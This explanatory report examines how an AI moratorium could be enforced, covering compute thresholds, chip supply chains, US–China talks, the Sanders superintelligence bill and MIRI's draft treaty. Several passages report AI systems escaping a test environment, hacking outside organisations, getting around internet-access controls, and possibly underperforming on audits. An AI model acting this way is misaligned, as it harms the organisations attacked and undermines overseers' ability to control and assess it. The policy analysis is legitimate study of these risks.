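# Enforcing an AI Moratorium, Compared with Sanctions, Sabotage and Military Deterrence

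## What would an AI moratorium forbid, and what does it take to enforce one?

An AI moratorium is a ban, temporary or open-ended, on developing artificial intelligence above a stated level of power. A national moratorium binds the companies and laboratories of one country, and that country's regulators, police and courts stand behind it. A global moratorium binds states, by treaty, and no world police force stands behind that. (In American politics "AI moratorium" has also meant a freeze on the individual states' own AI laws, which is a different thing.)

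A moratorium would usually target frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time. Some proposals instead target superintelligence, which is AI that substantially exceeds humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. Scripps News' *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (2026) describes a bill now before the US Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, that would cover both. Nobody can test for superintelligence until it exists, so a ban on superintelligence alone would in practice need a proxy that can be measured earlier, such as the size of a training run.

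The Trump administration now uses "super intelligence", or SI, for AI of every kind, so a US official who speaks of SI usually means AI in general.

### What frontier training needs

A developer trains a model by passing a vast quantity of text and other data through a neural network and repeatedly adjusting the network's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions. This takes chips, electricity, data, researchers and algorithms. Data and algorithms are easy to copy, and researchers can move abroad. Chips and power stations are large and expensive and stay where they are installed, so nearly every enforcement scheme starts with them.

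Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). For the standard kind of language model, it is approximately 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. The factor of 6 arises because each token requires about two operations per parameter to pass through the network (a multiplication and an addition) and about four more to calculate how to adjust the parameters. Training a model with a trillion parameters on 17 trillion tokens therefore takes roughly 10^26 FLOP.

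AI chips are specialised processors for training and running AI, and analysts often count them in equivalents of one model, Nvidia's H100. An H100 peaks at about 10^15 operations a second in the number format common in training, and a real run might achieve 40% of that. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would take 100,000 chips about 29 days, 10,000 chips most of a year, and 1,000 chips eight years. The 100,000-chip cluster would draw roughly 140 megawatts, including its servers and cooling, which is hard to hide from a grid operator.

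So a cheat can use fewer chips and train for longer, but only up to a point, and that point shifts as better algorithms lower the compute that a given capability requires. If, for illustration, the requirement halved every year, then after five years the same capability would take a thirty-second of the compute, and the thousand chips that once needed eight years would need three months. A moratorium that limited only chips and operations would become easier to evade each year unless its limits fell too, or unless it also restricted research on algorithms, which is far harder to detect. Training compute also excludes the computation that a model uses when it answers, and more of that can make the same model more capable.

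### Why so few firms make the chips

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and Google, AMD and some others design rivals. Nearly all of these firms have their chips made by one company, TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest layers of its most advanced chips with extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes. The fast memory that sits beside the processor comes almost entirely from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

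This is partly because a leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, but more because of accumulated know-how. ASML's machines make their light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second, and the company and its suppliers took decades to make that reliable enough for a factory. A newcomer has to match all of this before selling a competitive chip, and by then the incumbents have advanced further.

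A handful of governments can therefore decide who gets new top-end chips. China is the main exception because it is building its own supply chain. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Chinese are "probably many years behind", according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. Bessent was defending American chip restrictions at the time, so his estimate deserves some caution. But on the same day, President Trump said that "China makes chips too" and that the Chinese will make their own if America won't sell to them, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

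Controlling new chips is also weaker than controlling computing, because installed chips keep working and companies can rent chips in other countries. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that rented overseas data centres would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027 and smuggled chips another 7%, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The forecast predates the tighter American rules of November 2026.

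### Checking, punishing, threatening, preventing

Four things often run together under the word "enforcement", and it helps to pull them apart.

- Verification means finding out whether a party is keeping to an agreement. An inspector counts the chips in a data centre and compares the number with the one the owner declared.
- Enforcement covers whatever someone does to prevent, stop or punish a breach. A court fines a company that trained a model above the limit.
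- Deterrence prevents an act by threatening a cost that outweighs its benefit. A government warns that any country that breaks the ban will get no more chips, and a country that had meant to cheat thinks better of it.
- Physical prevention takes the choice away. A data centre without electricity trains nothing, whatever its owner wants.

Deterrence and physical prevention are both enforcement in the broad sense, but they fail for different reasons. Deterrence fails if the other side doubts the threat or wants the banned technology badly enough to defy it, while prevention fails if the other side finds another way to get the technology. Verification doesn't stop anyone by itself, but most other enforcement depends on it because nobody can punish an undetected breach.

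To stop a party that abandons an agreement, the breach must be detected and answered within the breakout time, which is how long that party needs to reach the forbidden capability. If inspectors take four months to notice a breach and governments take three more to respond, the penalty will come too late to stop a party with a breakout time of six months.

Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School who once headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (2026) that restraint makes sense for either country only if it is confident enough that the other is restrained too. If American laboratories slow down and Chinese ones don't, the United States gives up an advantage in what may be the century's most important technology. China faces the same risk if only its laboratories slow down. Wagman thinks perfect verification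 is impossible, and proposes instead to make cheating easy enough to detect, and its consequences serious enough, that each country is better off complying.

Roughly, a government complies when the gain from cheating is smaller than the chance of getting caught times the penalty. A government that expects superintelligence to bring lasting dominance may see a gain that no believable penalty can match. Wagman answers that neither country benefits from losing control of such a system. If that is true, the gain is much smaller, but only a government that believes in the danger will lower its estimate of the gain.

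Wagman would also change what the ban forbids. She proposes replacing a permanent speed limit with agreed warning signs, including rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts to manipulate evaluations, and unusual jumps in computing use. Developers would slow or pause specified steps when the signs show danger approaching faster than safeguards can keep up. This is probably easier to negotiate but looks harder to inspect, because most of the signs are in companies' internal records and only the jumps in computing use leave much of a trace elsewhere.

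### Whom a ban would have to stop

Domestic companies are the easiest case. A government can demand their records, send in inspectors and prosecute their executives, provided it wants to.

The United States and China would each find a moratorium hardest to enforce against the other. Both have their own researchers, data centres and nuclear weapons, and neither will submit to the other's courts.

Smaller states mostly import their AI chips, so suppliers can put pressure on them, but some could also host data centres for a company or government that wants to escape a ban at home. Non-state groups can't assemble 100,000 chips without being detected. They might steal a trained model, or download one whose developer has published its parameters, and governments can't use a treaty to recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. The algorithmic progress described above helps these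 groups most, because they can do more with a small stock of chips.

Governments have broadly four ways to stop such actors. The first is a moratorium, a law or treaty backed by inspections and penalties. The second is economic pressure through sanctions, which are penalties meant to change a state's behaviour, and export controls, which legally limit the sale of particular goods or technology abroad. The third is sabotage, which means deliberately damaging a programme, usually in secret and without open war. The fourth is military force, used either as a threat to deter a rival or in a preventive attack, which is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger later even though the rival is not about to attack. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance, combines sabotage with deterrence.

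A moratorium is only partly an alternative to sanctions, sabotage and military deterrence, because a treaty needs penalties, and sanctions or even strikes could serve as those penalties. A moratorium differs in that the parties accept the same limit, whereas a country can use the other three to hold a rival back while racing ahead itself. Current American chip policy is close to this, and Bessent defends it on the grounds that American laboratories must keep their lead.

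### Who wants a halt, and who refuses

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and strong public support. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two founders of modern AI research, signed it. An open letter of July 2026 was titled "Pacing the Frontier", and "pace" has been the more common word since.

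On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, one of the leading AI companies, called on his industry to slow down in an essay titled "We Must Pace the Frontier". Wagman summarises his plan as action first inside the companies, then among companies and governments, and finally worldwide, including China. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk quickly backed him. Eleven days later, Altman and Amodei told the UN Security Council that their companies would slow down if safety required it. Amodei suggested starting with something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and building up to systems that would let governments verify each other's commitments.

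A promise to slow down when necessary is much weaker than a prohibition, and it lets the company decide when slowing down is necessary. Bengio disputed the claim that companies are trapped in a race, telling the Council that the race is "the product of choices". Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, also gives a commercial reason for suspicion, pointing out that a few rich companies can most easily satisfy a regime of heavy testing and verification. Clement Delangue, who runs the AI platform Hugging Face, told the Council that the bigger danger is a few companies and countries controlling the technology. OpenAI's models had hacked his company that summer. When his team tried to use closed American models to defend it, the models' safeguards blocked the work, so the team turned to an open Chinese model.

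Senator Bernie Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate a pause with Chinese President Xi Jinping, modeled on Reagan's arms talks with Gorbachev. Representative Yassamin Ansari wants to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, and says this can't wait until 2027, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI, and two days later he posted "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that he rejected global regulation again in Shenzhen on 19 November, while Xi called for cooperation on safety.

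China's position does not amount to support for a halt. According to Xinhua's *AI development, governance require practice of true multilateralism* (2026), when a journalist asked about the American calls for a slowdown, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of preventing AI from getting out of control but did not endorse slowing down. He said China puts equal emphasis on development and security and wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. In July China also launched a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization with 29 countries, presented to the developing world as a way to share AI. Pakistan, a founding member, warned the Security Council against safety measures that become "instruments of denial of technology". Roytburg lists looser chip controls among Xi's top requests in September, and a Chinese government that accepted a moratorium would presumably want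 to negotiate those controls as well.

### What the US–China dialogue has produced

The two governments are talking all the same. After Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026, China announced a bilateral dialogue on AI with no date attached, and Washington at first issued no matching statement, as CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* noted. Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng then met in New York in September, and China's commerce ministry described the talks as the countries' first dialogue on AI. (The Biden administration had in fact held a round in Geneva in May 2024.)

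A White House fact sheet released late on 25 September announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would next meet by November, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, observed that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other.

Bessent said on 10 November that the coming Trump–Xi summit in Shenzhen would advance the dialogue, and that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Chinese readout of the summit, held on 19 November, promised greater cooperation on AI. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough and mentioned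 no separate session of the dialogue.

The talks did produce two outcomes, both announced orally. Bessent said on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans must take part in any major military decision involving AI. VOA reports that no written statement from the talks contains this, and according to TechRadar neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance or which operations count as major. In the terms used above, it is a rule without verification or enforcement. It also has less written backing than its predecessor of November 2024, when Biden and Xi affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and the White House included that in its published account.

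On the same Friday, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" on AI. KJZZ called this a new move for him and reported that he didn't say what the guardrails would be, when negotiators would draft them or how they would apply. The announcement doesn't contradict his refusal of global regulation, since a deal between two governments isn't global, but so far it doesn't limit any training run in either country. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

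## Could one country enforce a moratorium on its own companies?

A government already has power over the AI laboratories in its country. The harder parts are writing a rule that inspectors can apply and continuing to apply it while laboratories abroad keep developing AI.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The most sweeping American attempt at such a rule is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act of 2026, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus. Sanders introduced the Senate bill, S. 5493, on 23 September, and Casar introduced the House version, H.R. 10538, a day later, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* dates the introduction to 3 September, but that day the two men only announced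 "forthcoming legislation", according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted at the time that the full text wasn't out.

The sponsors narrowed the central definition in those three weeks. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered any system that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That might include chatbots already on sale. According to the sponsors' release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the later version covers AI that exceeds human performance across most domains. Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity,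 including by overthrowing the US government.

An inspector can't measure much of this directly, so the bill relies on two proxies. One is a list of "superintelligence precursor characteristics". According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), these include a system's capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions. HK01's *美國民主黨擬推法案永久禁超級AI 違規比照核武級可囚20年* adds evading shutdown commands, carrying out unauthorised cyberattacks and recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. The bill would ban systems with these characteristics as well as superintelligence itself.

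Some existing systems arguably already show the traits a moratorium might ban. According to MeriTalk, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment before they hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic's models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. Somebody would have to decide how much hacking skill or deception makes a model illegal, and a strict limit could take products off the market.

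The other proxy is training compute. A system would count as "advanced" if it was trained with at least 10^25 integer or floating-point operations. Including integer operations stops a developer from escaping the limit by changing the number format. At the rates worked out above, 10,000 H100s would reach the threshold in about a month and 1,000 in nine or ten months, so the rule would cover many models well below the current frontier. The head of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would adjust the threshold every year, which would let it fall as algorithms improve.

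Stan (2026) reports in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* that the pause on advanced systems would start at once and end when the department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Until then, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune a covered system, or deploy one that wasn't already public. (Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further for some purpose.) Read literally, this rule would stop a company from repairing a dangerous fault in a model that millions of people use. An exception for repairs would solve that, but companies could then pass off improvements as repairs.

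The end date is also odd. The president appoints the department's secretary, so a president who disliked the law could leave the department half empty. The pause would then legally last longer, but there would be no specialist agency to enforce it.

After the pause, any company that builds or sells advanced AI would need a federal charter. It would have to submit a plan before development and get final approval before public release. The department could inspect models and order a company to disconnect a dangerous one from the internet, modify it or make it inoperative, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*. The power to require a plan may be the most useful of these, because inspectors could compare the plan with how the company then used its chips.

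A company that commits a violation could lose its authorisation and forfeit the intellectual property and assets involved. It could also be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Company decision-makers, and individuals outside any company, could go to prison for up to 20 years for reckless violations, a penalty that executives can't pass on to shareholders. Sanders and Casar liken the term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Employees who don't make decisions could be banned from the industry for ten years, which gives engineers a reason to refuse an illegal order.

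A rival bill, S. 2938, would prohibit deployment of an advanced system unless the developer complied with a federal evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The text on congress.wiki sets a fine of at least $1 million a day. That comes to at least $365 million a year, which a developer expecting to win the race to superintelligence might choose to pay.

Sanders's U.S. Senate bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), introduced on 25 March, would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passes AI safeguards. Building sites are far easier to inspect than training runs, but companies could keep training models in existing data centres. The *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Rep. Trahan describes a milder approach, with rules for large frontier developers and a role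 for independent verification organisations.

None of this is close to becoming law. S. 5493 went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation, and H.R. 10538 to the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) described the proposal as unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress. Democrats then won both chambers in the midterm elections of 3 November, according to HK01, and Representative Ansari, one of the bill's original backers, called the next day for the party to make a pause its top priority from "day 1".

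But unpassed bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce theirs in January. Trump could also veto whatever they pass. He told the UN in September that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. His Executive Order 14409 rules out mandatory licensing before release. In June he created a voluntary scheme for developers to show the government their models before release, according to ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*.

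### Rules about what the chips are doing

Congress could also regulate how companies use their computing power, rather than how much goes into each model. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit forecasting group, sets out several ways to do this in *How to pace the US frontier*, which it wrote within about a week of the July 2026 open letter.

The bluntest option is a rule that frontier companies may use their compute only for inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests, and only for outside customers. A company could keep selling its existing models, but any chip that wasn't serving customers would have to sit idle, so the company couldn't train a new frontier model. Auditors with the access of a privileged employee would check that the work described as customer traffic really was.

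A company could cheat by outsourcing its research to a customer, which could run the model on thousands of problems, grade the answers and send back the best ones as training material. To prevent this, the rule would also bar companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what customers type. Even then, a company could stockpile training data before the rule took effect, and its engineers could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently.

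The serving rule looks easier to check than the 10^25 threshold. To apply the threshold, an inspector has to reconstruct the total operations behind each model, and a company can split a training run or mislabel it. To apply the serving rule, the inspector checks what the machines are doing now. The rule also leaves no spare compute for experiments on algorithms, so it would slow the algorithmic progress that makes compute limits obsolete. But it applies only to frontier companies, so a newcomer renting chips from a cloud provider could escape it unless the law also covered the provider.

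The AI Futures Project treats the full halt as a stopgap. A softer version would require a company to reserve, for example, 70% of its compute for outside customers and 25% for safety research, leaving 5% for making models more capable. Most research improves both safety and capability, and the company knows far better than the regulator which one it is pursuing. Auditors would therefore check that the company published the results and most of the code from its safety allocation, rather than try to classify the research. A company that used this allocation for capability research would fund all of the work but share the benefit with every competitor.

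Companies would avoid using their best algorithms in safety research that they had to publish, so they might learn less from it about their real systems. The group would start the safety allocation at about 5% and raise it if the research proved useful. Auditors would test the capabilities of internal models, and the government would tighten the allocations if progress stayed too fast. A company might train its models to underperform on those tests, so auditors would also look through its research records for signs of this.

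Another proposal restricts which models may help to build the next ones. Companies could use AI for AI research only if they had finished training it at least, say, nine months earlier. An auditor would have to review the activity of newer models and judge whether any of it amounted to AI research. Debugging a data pipeline might or might not count, and the group expects to need some trial and error. The rule would hinder companies little if AI turns out to be poor at speeding up AI research, so sceptics about runaway progress have less reason to oppose it.

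The most ambitious proposal is a ceiling on risk. Several independent assessors, each with employee-level access, would estimate the chance that a company's operations over a coming period lead to an irreversible AI takeover. The government would require the company to keep its risk, measured as a weighted average of these estimates, below a limit. The group's illustrative limit is about 1% a month for each of three companies. If the risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe over 17 months is 1 − 0.99^(3 × 17), or about 40%. The group admits that this is enormously high compared with the aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, but prefers it to the 75% it assumes for a race at full speed.

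The risk ceiling is probably the hardest of these rules to enforce, whatever its merits as a goal. An auditor can show a judge that chips were training a model when they should have been serving customers, but nobody can show that the true monthly risk was 1.3%. The group concedes that a government could use such assessments to punish a company it disliked, and that companies would pressure the assessors.

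The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could order a pause today with almost no preparation, and that interviews with whistleblowers might be enough to verify it if penalties were harsh. The Sanders bill would impose such penalties. Some company employees who could serve as witnesses have already endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind. Checks inside chips and cables would matter more in a moratorium between countries, because governments can tamper with hardware in ways that a company under American law probably wouldn't risk.

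### What the state and the companies have already stopped

In June 2026 Anthropic reportedly disabled two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after an export-control order. Export controls are an awkward tool for a moratorium, but they can also restrict what a company does at home. A company that serves a model over the internet is constantly supplying it to foreigners. American law can also treat the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export, and AI laboratories employ many foreign researchers. Such an order can quickly make a model commercially useless. It doesn't obviously stop the company from training the next one, and Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.1, on 1 September.

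The companies have also stopped some work voluntarily. OpenAI announced on 18 August that, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. It held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted outside cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. OpenAI paused again in September, this time for its most capable models, after an agent in training got around the controls on its internet access.

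These pauses show that a laboratory can halt a training run within days, without special hardware or a new agency. But in each case the company alone decided what to stop and when to resume.

Earlier promises have proved easy to revise. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders cites Anthropic's 2023 commitment to pause if its technology outran its safeguards, and complains that no company has taken meaningful steps to honour such promises. The complaint is a little harsh on OpenAI, which had already announced its August pause, but it is fairer about whether the promises last. Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic had loosened its commitment and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

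The White House Accord on Super Intelligence has the same weakness. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding". He and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September, committing the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The auditors might be useful later, because most of the proposals above depend on outsiders with access to company records, but for now there is no legal limit on training for them to check.

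### Would China catch up?

The main objection to a domestic moratorium is that foreign rivals would keep developing AI. Roll Call reported that Casar told reporters some people, including in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory pause without an international agreement. Trump described the stakes as "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that favours an international halt, has estimated that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months. The AI Futures Project puts the current US lead over China in capabilities at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted.

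The second figure can be longer than the first because Chinese developers get part of their speed from American ones. They use algorithms that American laboratories discovered, and they distil American models, which means training their own models on those models' answers. If they were six months behind when the Americans stopped, they would catch up in six months at their current speed, or in twelve if losing new American models and methods halved it.

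Nobody has observed such a halt, so the one-year estimate is a judgement about how much China depends on American work. It could be too generous, because under the rule that all compute goes to serving users, existing American models would stay on sale and Chinese companies could keep distilling them until their own models matched them. Those companies would lose only the help of the better American models that would otherwise have followed.

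Measured gaps between AI models help answer this question but can't settle it. In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared open models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The comparison shows roughly how long a capability takes to become available to everyone, which matters for criminals and terrorists as much as for states. It doesn't compare China with the United States, because some American companies publish models too and Chinese companies can keep their best ones private. The UK's AI Security Institute studied Chinese open-weight models in July 2026, but only on cyber tasks, and a country can be close behind in hacking and further behind in scientific research. Both comparisons also measure the gap while American companies are still developing AI, and it could change if a moratorium stopped them. Neither covers models that laboratories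 use internally but haven't released.

The AI Futures Project answers the objection more practically, arguing that a pause needn't be permanent. The United States could slow down while it has a lead and speed up again if Chinese dominance looked imminent. It might not even lose ground, because American companies are far from secure against state spies. If they raced ahead, China could steal a dangerous model soon after they built it, whereas a year spent on security might leave the United States with a larger lead when it mattered.

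That defence doesn't fit the Sanders bill very well. Whatever China did, the bill's pause would last until a US department had finished hiring and writing rules, and its ban on superintelligence would be permanent. To address competition from China, the bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use export controls against superintelligence programmes elsewhere. If those failed, Congress would have to choose between repealing the ban and letting a rival overtake the US. A domestic moratorium therefore seems sustainable on its own for months, perhaps a year, but a longer one would depend on other governments.

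### Leaving the country or going to court

A company could try to avoid the law by registering abroad, but it would still need chips and power there. Renting computing abroad and having its American staff log in from home would be easier. Congress could prevent this by extending the ban to Americans and American companies wherever they operate. It would have to do so explicitly, because US courts generally presume that a statute applies only inside the country. The United States could reach a foreign company with foreign staff only through its supply of American technology. Sanders's data-centre bill would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*.

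Researchers could also leave. If a few hundred moved to a country that welcomed them, they would take a good deal of unpublished knowledge with them, and a democracy can't do much to prevent that. No one knows how many would go.

Lawsuits would start sooner. Companies could argue that a model is speech, citing *Junger v. Daley* (2000), in which a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. They could also argue that the definition of superintelligence is too vague for a criminal law. A defendant facing 20 years in prison is entitled to know in advance what the law forbids, and "exceeds human cognitive performance" across most domains is hard to apply to a model that nobody has finished training. The 10^25 threshold is much less vulnerable to a vagueness challenge because a developer can calculate how much compute a training run will use before starting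 it.

The argument that the ban takes property without compensation looks weaker. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), the Supreme Court let Kansas outlaw brewing without paying a brewer whose buildings lost most of their value. A pause by executive order would be more open to legal challenge than one by statute, because the Court ruled in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) that agencies need clear authorisation from Congress for decisions of great economic importance.

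A judge might suspend the pause while a legal challenge was being heard, even if the challenge eventually failed. The AI Futures Project wants aggressive pacing to be in place by the time AI can fully automate software engineering, and its members' median estimates of when that will happen range from 2027 to 2030. If the earlier estimates are right, a case that took two years to reach the Supreme Court would still be undecided when AI reached that point.

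## Could inspectors tell whether a country was breaking a global moratorium?

A moratorium that lasts much longer than a year would need China to join, and neither Washington nor Beijing would take the other's word that it was complying. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI, a non-profit that favours an international halt, drafted a treaty with that distrust in mind in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would run the treaty together and press other states to join, because Scher and colleagues think a deal without global enforcement would last only a couple of years before the next developer caught up.

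### What MIRI's draft would limit

Any training run above 10^24 FLOP would be illegal. Developers would need approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, which an international technical body would monitor. Anyone could train a smaller model without reporting it. A separate cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to post-training, the further training of a model after its main training run. This cap would also cover every model that existed before the treaty, so a company couldn't take today's best model and spend another 10^24 operations improving it.

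These limits are low. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, so both would have been illegal. The threshold in the Sanders bill is ten times higher. Scher and colleagues call their numbers guesses, but they argue that nobody knows at what scale training becomes dangerous and that setting the limit too high would be far worse than setting it too low.

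Inspectors can't enforce a limit on operations unless they know where the chips are, so the draft also forbids anyone from keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and very few private individuals own that many. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same job or exchange data at more than 25 gigabits a second, which is faster than internet connections outside data centres. The ban also covers any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s (1,280 gigabytes), because large memories would make it easier to secretly spread one training run across many small sites.

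Governments would first locate existing chips using sales records, compulsory declarations, electricity data, satellite images, spies and whistleblowers. Owners would then have to put large clusters under monitoring, and inspectors would record new chips as factories made them. Inspectors would have continuing physical access to the monitored sites to check that the chips were running existing models or doing other permitted work.

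The two powers would also need a way to investigate suspicious, undeclared sites. The draft provides for challenge inspections, but the Executive Council has to approve them. The council starts with two members, the United States and China, and its proactive decisions require consensus. On its face, that lets either country block an inspection of its own sites. The draft partly makes up for this by protecting each country's right to monitor the other with satellites and other intelligence methods, which need no permission.

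### How long would cheating take?

If an H100 peaks at 2 × 10^15 operations a second, roughly its speed with 8-bit numbers, and a developer achieves half of that, sixteen chips would take 62.5 million seconds, or about two years, to perform 10^24 operations at their combined rate of 1.6 × 10^16 a second. The rate per chip is 2.5 times the one used earlier, which was for 16-bit numbers, so it errs towards overestimating how fast a cheat could train. The same calculation gives the other times in this table, where 5 × 10^26 FLOP stands for a large frontier run.

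| H100-equivalents | 10^23 FLOP (post-training cap) | 10^24 FLOP (ban on training) | 5 × 10^26 FLOP (large frontier run) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10 weeks | 2 years | 990 years |
| 1,000 | 28 hours | 12 days | 16 years |
| 10,000 | 3 hours | 28 hours | 19 months |
| 100,000 | 17 minutes | 3 hours | 2 months |

The 16-chip limit works quite well against someone training a model from scratch, but less well against someone who starts from a published model. They could use a legal cluster to exceed the post-training cap in ten weeks without any inspector seeing it.

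At a site with 100,000 chips, a developer could cross the main threshold of 10^24 operations in an afternoon. Monthly inspections would come too late, so monitoring there has to be continuous. But a model trained with that much computation is weak by current standards, and crossing the threshold doesn't by itself produce anything dangerous. William Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, estimates in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. At the rate assumed here, that comes to at least 10^27 operations, a thousand times the treaty's limit. A government trying to get ahead of the current frontier would have to keep cheating for months, which would give inspectors many more chances to notice.

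Breakout time therefore depends mostly on how many chips a government can seize and how far its permitted models are from the forbidden capability. If a government expels the inspectors from a site with 100,000 chips, other countries know at once that something is wrong, but they have perhaps two months to act before the first large training run finishes. With 500,000 chips, they have less than two weeks. Preparation and failed runs would add time to these estimates, but a government that had secretly prepared its data and software could start training the same day. It could also build on an existing frontier model, which would take far less computing.

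Scher and colleagues acknowledge this problem. If the parties scrapped existing AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They would leave the chips in place so that people can keep using current AI, and rely on other governments to respond quickly to violations. Negotiators could instead choose a breakout time first, then work out how many chips to allow, as the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran aimed to keep that country about a year from a bomb.

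A pause on training would probably also need a limit on new chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, a proposal under which the United States and China would pause in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. If both kept building data centres during the pause, they could comply and still become more dangerous to each other, because a secret project would need less time to reach the level at which AI was paused. If each country's stock of chips doubled every year, a training run that took two months at the start would take two days after five years. The paper concludes that an agreement holds only while each country still has time to answer a secret advance by the other.

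### Finding the chips

Inspectors could track new chips fairly easily, because so few firms make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), TSMC also dominates the advanced packaging that joins a processor to its memory, and no other firm can match its scale or yield. The paper proposes halting production at any factory whose output a government won't let inspectors track. It describes secret factories for frontier chips as infeasible today because they would have to be so large and complex. Their equipment is also hard to hide. Three Berkeley professors write in Mint that one of ASML's most advanced machines fills 20 trucks and three cargo planes when shipped.

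Chips that companies have already bought are a harder problem, as *The Closing Window* (2026) also argues. New chips will soon make up most of the world's computing power, but Scher and colleagues argue that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If the world had the equivalent of ten million H100s and a census found 99% of them, the missing 1% would be the equivalent of 100,000 H100s, enough to complete a large frontier training run in two months.

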